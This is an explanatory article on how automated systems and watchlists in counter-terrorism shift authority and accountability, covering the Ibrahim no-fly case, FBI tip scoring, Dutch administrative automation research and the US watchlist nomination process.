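# Algorithmic governance in counter-terrorism: how automated decision systems redistribute authority over security

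## What do automated systems decide in counter-terrorism?

Governments and companies use automated systems to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism. The systems compare travellers with lists of suspects, sort tips from the public, search bookings and payments for patterns, and find extremist posts. A result can lead to someone losing a flight, a visa or a bank account. Scholars use the term algorithmic governance for the wider practice of using software to apply the rules by which an authority sorts and steers people. Counter-terrorism is a difficult case because attackers are very rare and the grounds for suspecting somebody are often secret.

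On 2 January 2005 Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, went to San Francisco airport to fly to Hawaii. Officers handcuffed her and led her away because she was on the no-fly list, the US government's list of people who may not board a plane. The authorities let her fly the next day. She travelled on to Malaysia, and while she was there the US government revoked her student visa, as the trial court recounted in *Ibrahim II*.

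The computer played a small part in this. It correctly matched Ibrahim to an entry on the list, but she was on the list because of a human mistake. In 2004 an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, interviewed her and filled in a nomination, the form an agency uses to propose someone for a watchlist (a government list of people known or suspected to be involved in terrorism). According to Courthouse News, a legal news service, he nominated her to several watchlists for reasons that nobody has stated publicly. He didn't mean to put her on the no-fly list, but he ticked the boxes the wrong way round. He learned of the mistake eight years later, when lawyers questioned him under oath. Salon's *No-fly list nightmare's suspicious explanation* (2014) quotes the ruling in which Judge William Alsup likened the mistake to a surgeon removing the wrong finger.

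The form followed from a decision to nominate her, which Courthouse News tentatively connected to an FBI outreach programme among Muslims and Sikhs in the Bay Area. That decision depended on an earlier one by the government to keep a list of people who may not fly.

### The chain of decisions

Ibrahim's case involved no statistical model, so it helps to set a newer system beside it. Since September 2019 the FBI has used software to score the tips it receives by phone and online. The Department of Justice, the FBI's parent department, described the tool in its 2023 inventory of AI uses. Both cases run through roughly the same steps:

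1. Someone defines the category sought. "Too dangerous to fly" is one such category. The FBI's tool looks for "lead value": a tip has it if, for example, it leads to a referral to another agency or to an entry in Guardian, the bureau's threat-tracking system, or if it contains a threat to life. Plenty of tips with lead value have nothing to do with terrorism.
2. Someone chooses the data. For Ibrahim this was whatever the agent had gathered, reduced to ticked boxes. The FBI's tool works from the text of online tips and from written summaries of calls, so a caller's tone of voice counts for nothing unless somebody wrote it down.
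3. Officials write a rule, or engineers train a model. A written rule sets out conditions that a person can read and dispute. In training, engineers feed software many past cases with their outcomes, and the software adjusts its own formula until its output fits them. The FBI's training data came from staff who had reviewed earlier complaints. A model built that way is likely to repeat whatever those reviewers habitually overlooked.
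4. Someone sets the threshold, which is the score or degree of match above which the system raises a flag. A low threshold catches more of the people sought and also more people of no interest. In name matching, the same choice concerns how far a spelling or a birth date may differ and still count.
5. The software raises the flag, singling out a person, an account or a payment for attention.
6. An official reviews the flag, if the procedure requires it.
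7. Someone acts on it. This may mean refusing boarding, opening an inquiry or closing an account, and often it means letting the matter drop.
8. Someone corrects the errors. Alsup ordered the government to clear the mistaken designation from its records and to certify the correction for "every single government watchlist and database", in a passage that the travellers' rights site Papers, Please! (2014) reproduced. The wrong entry had by then had nine years in which to spread.

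A false positive is someone a system flags who does not belong to the target group. Ibrahim was a false positive for the no-fly list, since the agent who put her on it did so by mistake. The share of flagged people who are false positives depends a good deal on how rare real targets are among everyone screened.

People make most of the decisions in this chain, but different people usually make each one, which makes it harder to say who answers for the result. An accountable official has the legal power to decide, can be required to give reasons, and bears the consequences. The officers at the airport hardly fit that description, because they were acting on a judgement that an agent had recorded the year before. Kelley fits it better, but it took a lawsuit to get his account of the form, and until then he did not know there was anything to explain.

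### Four kinds of system

List matching, the kind of system that stopped Ibrahim, compares a person's details with entries that officials have already made, so it can find only people whom somebody has nominated. It typically errs by confusing two people with similar names or, as in her case, by correctly matching someone who should not have been on the list.

A screening rule flags anyone who fits a set of traits or behaviours, without needing a list of names. In a hypothetical example, a border agency might flag every booking that combines a certain route, a cash payment and a ticket bought on the day of travel. Airlines hold this sort of information in the passenger name record, the booking data on each traveller. An official can read such a rule and see why it flagged someone. But the rule would also flag innocent travellers, such as someone on that route who paid cash for a same-day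 ticket because a relative had died.

A learned risk score is a model's numerical estimate, based on past cases, of how likely a new case is to be of interest. Nobody writes down the traits the model should look for. The FBI's lead value works this way, although it ranks tips rather than people. McKendrick (2019) noted in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that algorithms were already helping security services prioritise terrorist suspects.

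Classifiers sort posts, videos, money transfers and other items into categories such as "terrorist content" or "suspicious payment". Private companies run many of these classifiers. McKendrick described technology companies that combined expert staff with predictive tools to disrupt terrorist activity on their platforms, sometimes because governments had demanded action. She wrote that the legal duty to report suspicious transactions had encouraged the use of AI in finance.

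A score becomes a classifier when it is given a threshold. The FBI's tip software has been used in both ways. It scored calls and online tips, and it also screened social media posts directed at the bureau. There were so many posts that only those scoring above a set threshold went forward for review.

That filter acted alone. If a post fell below the threshold, the software had in effect decided that no reviewer would see it. The main risk is a missed threat, which is hard to notice because no one reads the post or has reason to complain about it. The Department of Justice gave no assurance of human review for the tip score, but for another FBI tool in the same inventory, which recognises objects in images and video, it stated that a human reviews every result and that no action follows automatically from the algorithm alone.

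Other systems only inform an official, at least formally. A hit on a screening rule normally leads to questions or a search, and an officer decides what happens next. A no-fly match is an intermediate case. People carry out the refusal, but the government has fixed the consequence in advance, so gate staff have little to decide. Platform and payment classifiers can either inform a person or act on their own. For example, a company can send a flagged post to a moderator or let the software block it before anyone has looked at it.

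Software's influence also depends on whether it acts before or after human review. In June 2024, Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's Cyber Division said that language software checked tips after a person had assessed them, in case staff had missed something, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Such software can flag something staff missed but cannot keep a tip from being read. Software that ranks tips before anyone reads them has more influence, even if a human makes every formal decision, because it determines what the human sees first.

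### Why states adopted them after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, pushed governments towards stopping plots before a crime took place. An ordinary criminal investigation works back from an offence to a suspect, but prevention has no offence to start from, so it depends on some kind of prediction. McKendrick argued that prediction had always been central to counter-terrorism and that the open question was whether AI could do it better.

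The attacks also exposed a failure to share information. The CIA had learned in early 2000 that one of the later hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not ask for him to be put on a watchlist until August 2001. Shared lists and linked databases were the obvious remedy. They also allowed one agency's error to spread to all the others, which is why Alsup's order had to cover every database.

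After the Hamas attacks on Israel of 7 October 2023, the FBI had more than 75 terabytes of data to review, including over 75 search warrant returns (the data that companies hand over under a warrant). The bureau's director, Kash Patel, wrote in a Fox News opinion article in May 2026 that a single return can hold 180,000 messages and occupy six or seven analysts, working every day, for four or five weeks. If all 75 were that large, one analyst would need about 35 to 50 years to read them. In September 2024, the FBI's then deputy director, Paul Abbate, said the bureau usually received about 4,000 tips a day and had recently received more than 7,000 in one day, according to The Washington Times (2024).

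Investigators traditionally worked outwards from known suspects to their contacts, a method of limited use against someone who has none. Christopher Raia, the FBI's co-deputy director, said in ABC News' *Top FBI official warns 9/11 is still inspiring terrorists inside America* (2026) that the bureau was much better placed than in 2001 to stop a large, sophisticated plot, but that people who radicalise themselves online at home were far harder to detect. McKendrick described an alternative, which is to analyse the routine activity of a whole population and look for what sets a few people apart.

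McKendrick saw a possible gain for privacy, since accurate prediction would let the authorities leave most people alone. The gain would be large if the predictions were good, but the authorities would have to analyze everyone's data before they could clear anyone. She called the idea "speculative but feasible" and wanted legal limits on what officials could do with the results.

### The FBI's use of AI in 2026

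Patel's article gave the fullest account of how the bureau now handles tips. When someone phones the National Threat Operations Center, the FBI's tip line, software transcribes the call, drafts a summary of the threat and searches the bureau's database for related open threats. Every tip also receives a lead value, which flags the most threatening calls for the Threat Intake Examiners who assess them. Patel added in October that leads then go to field offices, which can send people to deal with them, and that information could previously take three days to arrive. His comments appeared in *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026), a Fox News story carried by the Georgia radio station WRGA.

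He has been firm that the software supplements staff and does not replace them. He has also said of the tips that humans on their own "would never sift through them all", as Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible, but the second implies that the ranking affects how tips are handled, because if staff cannot get through every tip promptly, the score helps decide which ones wait.

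Patel credited the process with stopping a planned mass shooting at a North Carolina preschool. It may well have helped, but he did not say what the tip contained or how it scored. An examiner would probably have acted on an explicit threat to a school anyway, so the benefit could have been speed more than detection. Patel also said that the bureau's translation models were roughly 80% accurate and that linguists could concentrate on the remaining 20%. They can do that only if the software can mark the passages it got wrong; otherwise, they have to check the whole text.

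The practice is also older than Patel suggested when he wrote that AI had "almost zero role" at the FBI before he arrived in 2025. The tip score had been running for more than five years by then, and the bureau had listed 19 uses of AI in 2024. The clearer change is in scale. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) reports that the FBI listed 50 uses in the inventory the Department of Justice posted in January 2026. By August, the bureau's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, was citing 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). Approved uses are not necessarily deployed, and the FBI said the additional uses would appear in the next annual inventory, so the gap does not by itself show concealment. But for months at a time, the public list covers well under half of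 the uses the bureau has approved.

The entries that do appear give little detail. Nine of the 50 were "high-impact", the government's label for uses that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. In January, the FBI had not completed the required risk-management steps for any of those nine, and the department then missed the 3 April deadline for completing them. Unnamed vendors supplied all but one of the high-impact systems. Noyes said an AI review board tests each use and has sent some back as not ready, but she gave no results. The department called its inventory incomplete and said it had withheld some information under existing laws and policies, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

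Patel did not say how often the tip line's lead value is wrong, who sets any threshold, or whether an examiner eventually reads every low-scoring call. He also did not say whether the 2026 tool is the 2019 model or a replacement. The bureau has a fair reason to withhold some of this, since a person who knew how the score worked could word a threat to get a low score. That reason does not justify withholding the vendors' names or the unfinished risk assessments.

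## What does it mean to say that automation moves authority?

The FBI's filter for social media posts probably took no legal power from the staff who assess tips, but whoever set its threshold decided which posts those staff would never see. Writers on automation often describe this kind of change as authority moving from officials to software, or to the people who build it. That claim is hard to check because "authority" can mean several things.

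Formal authority is the lawful power to make a decision. Effective authority belongs to the person whose choice settles the outcome in practice. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it, whether to a court, a superior, a parliament or the person affected. A judge who refuses a search warrant usually has all three. In Rahinah Ibrahim's case, the government had the formal authority to keep her off the plane, but the boxes Agent Kelley ticked settled the outcome, and for eight years nobody made him explain them.

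One test of effective authority is whose choice, made differently, would have changed the outcome. Ibrahim would probably have boarded her flight if Kelley had filled in the form as he meant to, but almost certainly not if the only difference had been which officer was on duty at the airport. Several people's choices can each change the outcome of a single case, so the test works better over many cases. If automation has moved authority to the people who configure a system, results should depend more on the settings than they did before, and less on which official is on duty.

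In Ibrahim's case, a form and a shared list were enough to separate the person who decided from the people who acted, so a critic of a new system has to show that it moved authority further than the forms and lists it replaced.

Another measure is how often officials overrule the software, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose reviewers confirm 990 of every 1,000 flags. They may be doing their job well if about ten of the flags were wrong, but if 300 were wrong, they are approving almost anything that reaches them, and whoever configured the system holds the effective authority. Somebody has to check a sample of the flags independently to tell which is happening.

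### From the front desk to the design office

A well-documented shift of this kind took place in Dutch student grants. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) begins with a grants office where officials had wide discretion. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were doing, and might award a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The political scientist Michael Lipsky had called such officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that their daily choices effectively became public policy.

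Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the officials had less discretion. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer produced the decision, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected.

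Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had survived automation but had moved from the officials who decided individual cases to the people who design the systems. Laws contain vague terms, and system designers, legal staff and IT experts have to settle what those terms mean before a computer can apply them. Their interpretation then governs every case, often with no official who can depart from it. For example, designers had turned a rule on students' travel expenses into software in a way that an administrative court did not accept. Since the court could read the rule differently, the designers had evidently made a choice about what it meant.

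It is less clear how far the argument applies to counter-terrorism. Bovens and Zouridis limited it to "decision factories", agencies that process thousands of routine cases, and left open whether policing would follow. They also thought that software suited laws with an if/then form. Speeding laws work this way, because a camera records the speed and a fixed fine follows. Counter-terrorism laws often depend on vaguer judgments, such as whether a person poses a threat or whether a suspicion is reasonable, which ought to make automation harder. If an agency automates these judgments anyway, its designers have to supply far more of the law's meaning, and if they train a model on past cases, nobody has to write that meaning down.

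Eighteen years later, the two returned to the subject with a third author in *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). They pointed out that formal authority had not moved, since a minister or senior manager still had to approve each new application. At the agency that collects Dutch traffic fines, however, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and periodically proposed changes to the system. Although the group had no formal power to decide, it steered much of the software's development.

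They also reported research that fits the theory less well. Inspectors whose agencies had adopted new technology found ways to protect their discretion. In a 2007 study, Jorna and Wagenaar concluded that front-line officials in automated agencies had kept their discretion, which had only become harder to see. An official who can't change the computer's answer may still choose what to type in. Kelley influenced Ibrahim's case in this way.

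### What reaches the reviewer

Ordinary agencies also use software to choose which cases reach an official. Zouridis and colleagues described a system at the Dutch tax authority in which the computer decided about 90% of 11 million returns a year and fraud-risk rules selected the rest for officials. An official might have considerable discretion in deciding a return but no say in which returns she received.

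In *Securing with algorithms*, Amoore and Raley (2017) argued that algorithms "authorize" what a security analyst sees, because the analyst sees only what the system selects. When a model has derived its own rules from the data, the analyst has no meaningful way to examine why it selected one person and not another. Amoore and Raley concluded that the decision no longer belongs to a single moment or person. They therefore objected to placing responsibility solely on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the system's output.

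Their essay introduces a journal's special issue and argues mainly from concepts, so it explains how authority could move but gives little idea of how often it does. The claim about selection is hard to dispute, though it would apply equally to a clerk who sorted the post. The claim about explanation depends on the model, because some models show which factors raised a score and others give an analyst almost nothing to use.

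The conclusion that nobody in particular decides is more doubtful. Amoore and Raley themselves listed human decisions that sit inside an algorithm, including which training data to use, where to set the threshold and how to verify the model before use. Somebody made each of those choices, and if the agency kept a record, a court or an inspector could ask that person about it. People may still be responsible for a decision that is spread over many of them.

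### Shared databases and private data

Designers and analysts may work for the agency whose decisions they shape, but many security systems also rely on data that companies hold and on databases that several states share. The legal scholar Gavin Sullivan has studied these connections under the name "infra-legalities" and set out the approach in an article on method (Sullivan, in *Law, technology, and data-driven security*). According to the University of Edinburgh's *infra legalities* page, his project examines how data infrastructures and legal processes "co-produce each other" at borders, on online platforms and in watchlists. Roughly, the law limits what a database may hold, and what the database can do then influences what lawmakers and officials allow.

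Europol, the European Union's police agency, shows how this can happen. Van den Meerssche (2025), in *Public–Private Cooperation in Global Security Governance*, described how the agency built up very large datasets that included people with no established link to crime. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, opened an investigation in 2019 and ordered Europol to delete such data. In June 2022 the EU adopted a regulation that let Europol go on analysing such data for up to 18 months after receiving it, including data it already had, which made the order ineffective. The regulation also let Europol receive personal data directly from private parties, potentially including technology platforms, banks or airlines, rather than through a member state.

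Van den Meerssche read this as a shift in power, in which Europol gains authority as the hub for the data, companies gain a place in policing because they produce the data, and the line between public and private power blurs. The data did come before the legal mandate, but the EU changed Europol's formal authority through legislation, which people could read and oppose. The companies' position is also less clear than this reading suggests. A firm that hands over records on request has not decided anything about the people in them. It has effective authority when its own choices about what to collect, flag or pass on determine who comes to the attention of the police.

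Anwar and Klonowska (2025), in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, applied similar ideas to the FSPRT, a French watchlist of people suspected of radicalisation. Officials rank people on the list by "dangerousness", and the rank affects which body watches them. In 2018 the domestic intelligence service was closely monitoring about 11,000 people in the top segment, while local institutions and educational committees dealt with those at the bottom. The authorities do not publish the criteria in detail. The practical effect of being legally labelled a suspect therefore depends on a ranking that the suspect cannot see.

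*Global Governance by Data* (Johns, Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche, 2026) extended this way of thinking to fields as different as labour, migration and war. This approach is useful for finding influence that a chart of legal powers would leave out. It is less useful for assigning responsibility when laws, databases, companies and officials jointly produce a suspect and the suspicion is wrong.

### Who sees the errors and who gives the reasons

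An earlier paper by Fleur Johns, *The Turn to Data Analytics and International Law* (2014), approached the problem of answering for errors by examining what she called the "list-plus-algorithm", in which automated analysis helps to fill a list and the list then guides further automated searches. One of her examples was the UN Security Council's sanctions list of people associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban. A state proposing a name must give some indication of the association, and this information often comes from automated web searches. The list identifies people but does not include the reasons for listing them. In 2008, after litigation, the UN began adding short narrative summaries, which Johns called "more bedtime story than reasoned justification".

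When a rule catches too many people or too few, lawyers usually propose redrawing it. Johns objected that this assumes the people who notice the errors can also change the design. Often they can't. Travellers and border staff see the wrong matches, but the design may belong to a contractor who worked on one part of a brief and left the consequences to the "end users". This division of moral labour lets each group treat the hard question as someone else's. Johns cited Louise Amoore's interviews with designers of security software, which suggested that whether an element stayed in an algorithm could depend as much on whether it looked "pretty" on the screen as on whether it fitted the purpose.

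Johns (2015), in *Global Governance Through the Pairing of List and Algorithm*, saw some benefits in this, since data analysis might direct resources to the places that need them most and lists help states carry out international rules. But Johns doubted that transparency was the answer, because seeing clearly through such systems seemed almost impossible. Bovens and Zouridis had recommended transparency, and wanted agencies to put their decision trees and checklists online so that citizens could check them and designers would expect questions. This is sensible for student grants, but publishing the design of a terrorism screen would help people avoid being flagged, which is another reason to doubt that transparency is the answer. An agency can still show the design to a judge or an inspector without publishing it.

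*States' Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), an independent foundation, also makes an argument centred on the duty to give reasons. A state must show that a restriction on a suspect is necessary. When an agency uses machine learning to identify threats, people collect the training data and choose the learning method, and the system then assesses whether a given individual is dangerous. Because states have no agreed definition of terrorism, the model's output may in effect supply one, and its designers may be unable to explain how the model produced that output. The paper concludes that the task of justifying necessity therefore shifts "to some extent" from the authority to the system.

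Software cannot appear in court or be dismissed, so the duty to answer for decisions stays with the authority, but its ability to perform that duty may weaken. ICCT's example was RADAR-iTE, a tool that German police introduced in 2017 to assess the risk posed by potential Islamist attackers. Officials still choose how to respond to someone it rates as high-risk, with options ranging from telephone surveillance to preventive detention. If a judge asks why detention is necessary and the official can point only to the rating, the judge learns very little about the person.

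The argument is weaker on the human role. Officials also decide what level of risk triggers action, and they can look for other evidence before they act. If the law required independent evidence for every restriction, little of the justification would shift. How much shifts therefore depends on both the model and the rules for using it.

### The case for automation

The defence of automation starts with what officials do when nobody constrains them. The economist Friedrich Hayek feared that the welfare state would leave individuals helpless before an uncontrollable bureaucracy. The Dutch grants office was a small example of this, where a student's income could depend on her sex or on whether an official happened to look out of the window. Coglianese and Lai note in *Assessing Automated Administration* that errors and biases in human judgement and group decisions are well documented and have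 sometimes led to major tragedies.

A written rule in software treats the same facts the same way every time. Bovens and Zouridis accepted this, and cited a study in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when they were fully supported by expert systems, which are programs that apply coded rules. Software can also record the data it used, the version of the rule and the threshold on that day, so an inspector can run the case again. That is impossible with an officer's impression of a nervous traveller. One office can also be responsible for the rule. When the Dutch court rejected the interpretation of the travel-expenses rule built into the software, that interpretation had applied to everyone. Under the old system, each official might have interpreted the rule differently.

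In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr tested machine learning against the main legal doctrines that limit American agencies: the restrictions on delegating government power, the right to a fair procedure, the ban on discrimination, and the duty to give reasons. They concluded that agencies could use it comfortably within all of these limits. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese went further and suggested that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than people are. His reasoning is presumably that officials specify a program's goal, while a human subordinate may have other goals.

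These are good arguments, and critics of automation too often compare it with an ideal official. They are strongest for ordinary administration, which was Coglianese and Lehr's subject. A benefits agency can publish its rule, and a claimant who gets the wrong amount will usually notice and complain. In counter-terrorism the rule is often secret, and an agency may never learn whether a person it flagged was dangerous. A record is of limited use if nobody outside the agency can see it. Consistency also does harm when the rule is bad or a model has learned past reviewers' biases, because the same mistake then affects everyone.

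In the study of expert systems, most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suspected that the half-automated office might be worse than either the old system or full automation. Since many counter-terrorism systems leave the last step to a person, this may be the more relevant finding, and experiments on reviewers can test it directly. Coglianese and Lehr also warned agencies against using algorithms carelessly. In a short summary of their article, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) wanted officials to keep ways to engage with the public empathetically.

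The two sides disagree more about whether to welcome the change than about what happens. Defenders say that automation takes discretion from scattered officials and concentrates it in a rule. Bovens and Zouridis say that discretion passes to the people who design the rule, and both can be true of the same system. Whether the result is good or bad depends on whether the people who gain discretion have to answer for how they use it. A minister who approves a threshold and defends it before parliament is easier to hold to account than a hundred border officers, but a contractor's engineer who picked the threshold because it worked in testing is much harder to hold to account.

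### Questions for judging a system

Five questions help to show where authority lies in a particular case. A useful answer names a person or an office.

1. Who defined the category? If a legislature did so in a statute, the public can read the definition and object to it. If engineers trained a model on earlier reviewers' choices, as with the FBI's tip score, the working definition comes from those choices, and perhaps no senior official has ever approved it.
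2. Who set the threshold? An agency should be able to say who chose it, when, and what balance they struck between missed threats and false positives. If it simply kept the vendor's default, a company has effective authority over everyone whose score is close to the line.
3. Who can overrule a flag, and how often do they? A reviewer needs the underlying information and enough time to use it, as well as the legal power. It is also worth asking who can examine the cases that raised no flag, since those may include the missed threats.
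4. Who must give reasons, and to whom? The reasons should concern the person and go beyond the score. A secret explanation to a judge provides some accountability, though less than one that the affected person can answer.
5. Who can correct the result? The person who spots an error may have no access to the record, and the person with access may not know about the error, as in Ibrahim's case. Copies are a further difficulty. Zouridis and colleagues found that when Dutch agencies withdrew a decision, their systems sometimes could not delete the code that recorded it. Staff could only add a note that it was wrong, and other agencies relied on the same data for decisions of their own.

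## Who decides that a person belongs on a terrorist watchlist?

In the United States, the Threat Screening Center makes the final decision on who goes on the terrorist watchlist. The FBI runs the centre, known until March 2025 as the Terrorist Screening Center, with staff on loan from other agencies. *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes it as the "final arbiter" of nominations. But the centre relies on files that other agencies have assembled and applies a standard that a committee of agencies maintains. Border officers, airlines and police then act on entries they had no part in writing.

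### From nomination to entry

A record begins with information from police, an intelligence agency, an embassy or a foreign government. A federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency then uses it to nominate the person. The agency must show reasonable suspicion that the person has engaged, is engaging or intends to engage in terrorism, which includes preparing or aiding it. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), an audit of how local police use the list, adds that the nominator must rely on "articulable intelligence or information", so a hunch that nobody can explain is not enough.

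The bar is still low, roughly the level of suspicion American police need to stop someone in the street for a few minutes. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, which builds on a 2023 study by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, objects that a nominator need only think someone might meet the criteria, even if that person probably does not. That is a fair description, although a list meant to prevent attacks would be of little use if it held only people whose guilt was proven. The bigger difficulty is that a watchlist entry, which no judge approves beforehand, can stay in place for years, while an officer who stops a pedestrian has to let them go if nothing comes of it.

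The next step depends on whether the case is international or domestic. In international cases, the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), part of the office that oversees US intelligence, keeps TIDE, a classified database of identities and allegations, and passes information from it to the Threat Screening Center. In purely domestic cases, the FBI alone investigates and nominates people for the watchlist. Because the FBI also runs the Threat Screening Center, it can handle a domestic case entirely by itself, from the first tip to the final decision.

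A nomination also needs enough identifying information, such as a name, date of birth, photographs, fingerprints or iris scans, for an analyst to tell whether a traveller is the person in the record. The minimum varies between parts of the list, and the government keeps the details secret. Officials at the nominating agency check the file first, then officials at NCTC or the FBI, and finally officials at the centre. One of these reviewers might have caught Agent Kelley's mistake in the Ibrahim case, but only by comparing the boxes he ticked with his reasons for ticking them.

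The finished entry is unclassified and mainly identifies the person, while the classified allegations stay in the source database. This lets the government send the entry to a border officer without exposing an informant. It also means the officer cannot judge whether the suspicion is well founded.

Removal follows the same route. *The Terrorist Watchlist*, Sacco's report for the Congressional Research Service, explains that officials use "nomination" for any proposed change to a record, including a deletion or a downgrade. If the FBI investigates someone and finds no link to terrorism, it is supposed to close the case and ask the centre to remove the name. Because somebody has to make that request, forgotten entries tend to stay on the list.

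### Where the record goes

The list has several subsets, each with its own test. GAO described their effects on US persons, meaning citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents.

| Subset | Test | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a threat of terrorist violence of a specified kind | Cannot board flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus criteria the government keeps secret | Extra airport screening, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
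| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | Much the same as the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Watchlist exceptions | Falls short of reasonable suspicion, but the person has a connection to a known or suspected terrorist | Loss of fast-track airport security; closer immigration checks for permanent residents |

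The people in the last row are on the list because of their connection to somebody else, and officials have not shown reasonable suspicion of terrorism against them personally.

Software handles more of the process once the centre has accepted a record. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) keeps a synchronised copy of the list and distributes entries to its own branches. Some entries also reach fusion centres, the state-run offices that pool information about threats. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) receives the two selectee lists for screening airline passengers, and the State Department uses the list for visas. Some records go into the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police search during traffic stops. Agencies also consult the list for passports, security clearances and background checks on gun buyers. A listing does not automatically disqualify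 an applicant, so the agency handling the application must still decide.

Foreign governments that have signed sharing arrangements also receive records, and some supply the information behind nominations. This creates a risk of false confirmation. If one government's weak suspicion leads to an entry on the American watchlist, a second government may treat that entry as independent evidence.

When a search produces a possible match, the agency or officer contacts the Threat Screening Center, where an analyst decides whether the person is the one on the watchlist. If not, US Customs and Border Protection can create an override record so that its officers don't pull the traveller aside next time, and TSA has a "Cleared List" for a similar purpose. These corrections apply to each agency's own screening, so an override at the border would not by itself prevent an alert at a traffic stop.

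### What the police officer decides

Local police accounted for only about 5% of confirmed encounters with people on the list between fiscal years 2019 and 2024. But those encounters involved 2,198 state, local and tribal agencies across all 50 states, and GAO's 2026 audit found that much depended on the individual officer.

The officer or a dispatcher runs a name through the database. If the software finds a possible match, it displays an alert with a number to call and an instruction not to tell the person about the list. The officer may decide not to call, for instance if the driver clearly isn't the person in the record. The centre accepts this because it could not handle a call about every possible match. If the officer does call, the analyst asks questions, searches other databases and tries to establish the person's identity. The officer then follows their own department's rules.

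GAO interviewed police officials in four states. In 12 of 26 interviews, officials said that their officers did not always call when they should. Some officers didn't know what the list was for, and others missed the alert because it was "buried" among other results on the screen. In half the interviews, officials doubted that all their officers were ready to handle an encounter with someone on the list. GAO warned that an officer who misunderstands an alert might improperly arrest someone or overlook a person the FBI wants to know about.

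These interviews cannot establish a national rate, and the FBI does not have one either. A unit at the centre once compared samples of alerts with the calls it had received and contacted departments whose officers had not called. The unit closed about five years before the audit, partly for lack of resources. The interagency guidance on watchlisting does not specifically apply to local police, and the centre held only 43 outreach events for them in six years. In 23 of the 26 interviews, officials knew of no current outreach events.

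*Mislabeled as a Threat*, a 2023 staff report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, had criticized the lack of clarity about how widely the government shared the list outside federal agencies. The audit partly answers that question by showing which kinds of police agency receive alerts. Much less is known about what officers do when they receive an alert but don't call.

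### Who writes the standard

The Watchlisting Advisory Council, an informal body of federal agencies, maintains the guidance on what counts as reasonable suspicion and how much identifying information agencies need. The Threat Screening Center and NCTC co-chair the council, so the two offices that review nominations also lead the committee that sets the rules for reviewing them. Their experience of difficult cases helps them write workable rules, but they also have an interest in rules they find easy to meet.

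The council's guidance was last updated in 2023. An older version, The Intercept's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance*, is public because someone leaked it. It has separate chapters on the minimum identifying information and the minimum evidence against a person, but those details may no longer apply.

It is also unclear which official answers for the council. When GAO recommended that the council set overall deadlines for handling complaints, it addressed the recommendation to the attorney general, who is responsible for the FBI, and repeated it almost word for word to the director of national intelligence, who is responsible for NCTC. GAO added that the council could, if necessary, refer the deadlines to the National Security Council, the president's coordinating body. Congress could not summon any single minister or agency head as the author of a change to the standard, even though such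 a change could affect a very large number of entries.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, addressed some of these problems in a January 2025 report. It asked the council to set up a procedure for periodic reviews, in which the centre would check whether records were still accurate and remove people who no longer belonged on the list. It wanted a "more proactive review" of the entries on Americans in particular and recommended annual reporting. It also asked agencies to test whether two newer kinds of information made the list more accurate. One was "substantive mitigating information", which probably means evidence in a person's favour. The other was a type of identifying detail that agencies introduced in 2023 and would not let the board describe.

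GAO's recommendations suggest that reviews of entries on Americans, which the government had long said took place every year, were less systematic than that implied. GAO recommended that NCTC create a process for reviewing its own nominations of US persons each year and set deadlines for removals and corrections. It also recommended that the Threat Screening Center develop a way to monitor whether its twice-yearly reviews of US persons were on schedule. The agencies that commented agreed with all the recommendations addressed to them, but 23 of the 24 were still open in August 2025. Meanwhile, the oversight board lost most of its members and had only one by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

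A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the homeland security secretary to check that every new watchlist nomination from the department is free from error, and to audit its nominations of U.S. persons each year. The department is only one of several nominating agencies, so the bill would leave most of the process unchanged.

### Benefits, size and accuracy

Congress and the intelligence agencies credit the list with bringing together scattered information about suspects and giving it to the officials who encounter them. GAO calls it a "key tool" for identifying people who may be a threat. The CIA's delay in nominating one of the 2001 hijackers shows why officials need this information. An encounter can also produce new information. If an officer calls from a traffic stop, investigators may learn where a suspect is and what car he is driving.

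The public has much less evidence of how often the list has stopped an attack. The Brennan Center had recommended that the government develop ways to measure whether the list works, and Just Security criticised the oversight board for avoiding the subject. Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can observe the trips that suspects decided not to make, but the government could publish other figures, such as how many encounters led to an arrest or a new investigation. It currently treats even the number of police encounters as too sensitive to release.

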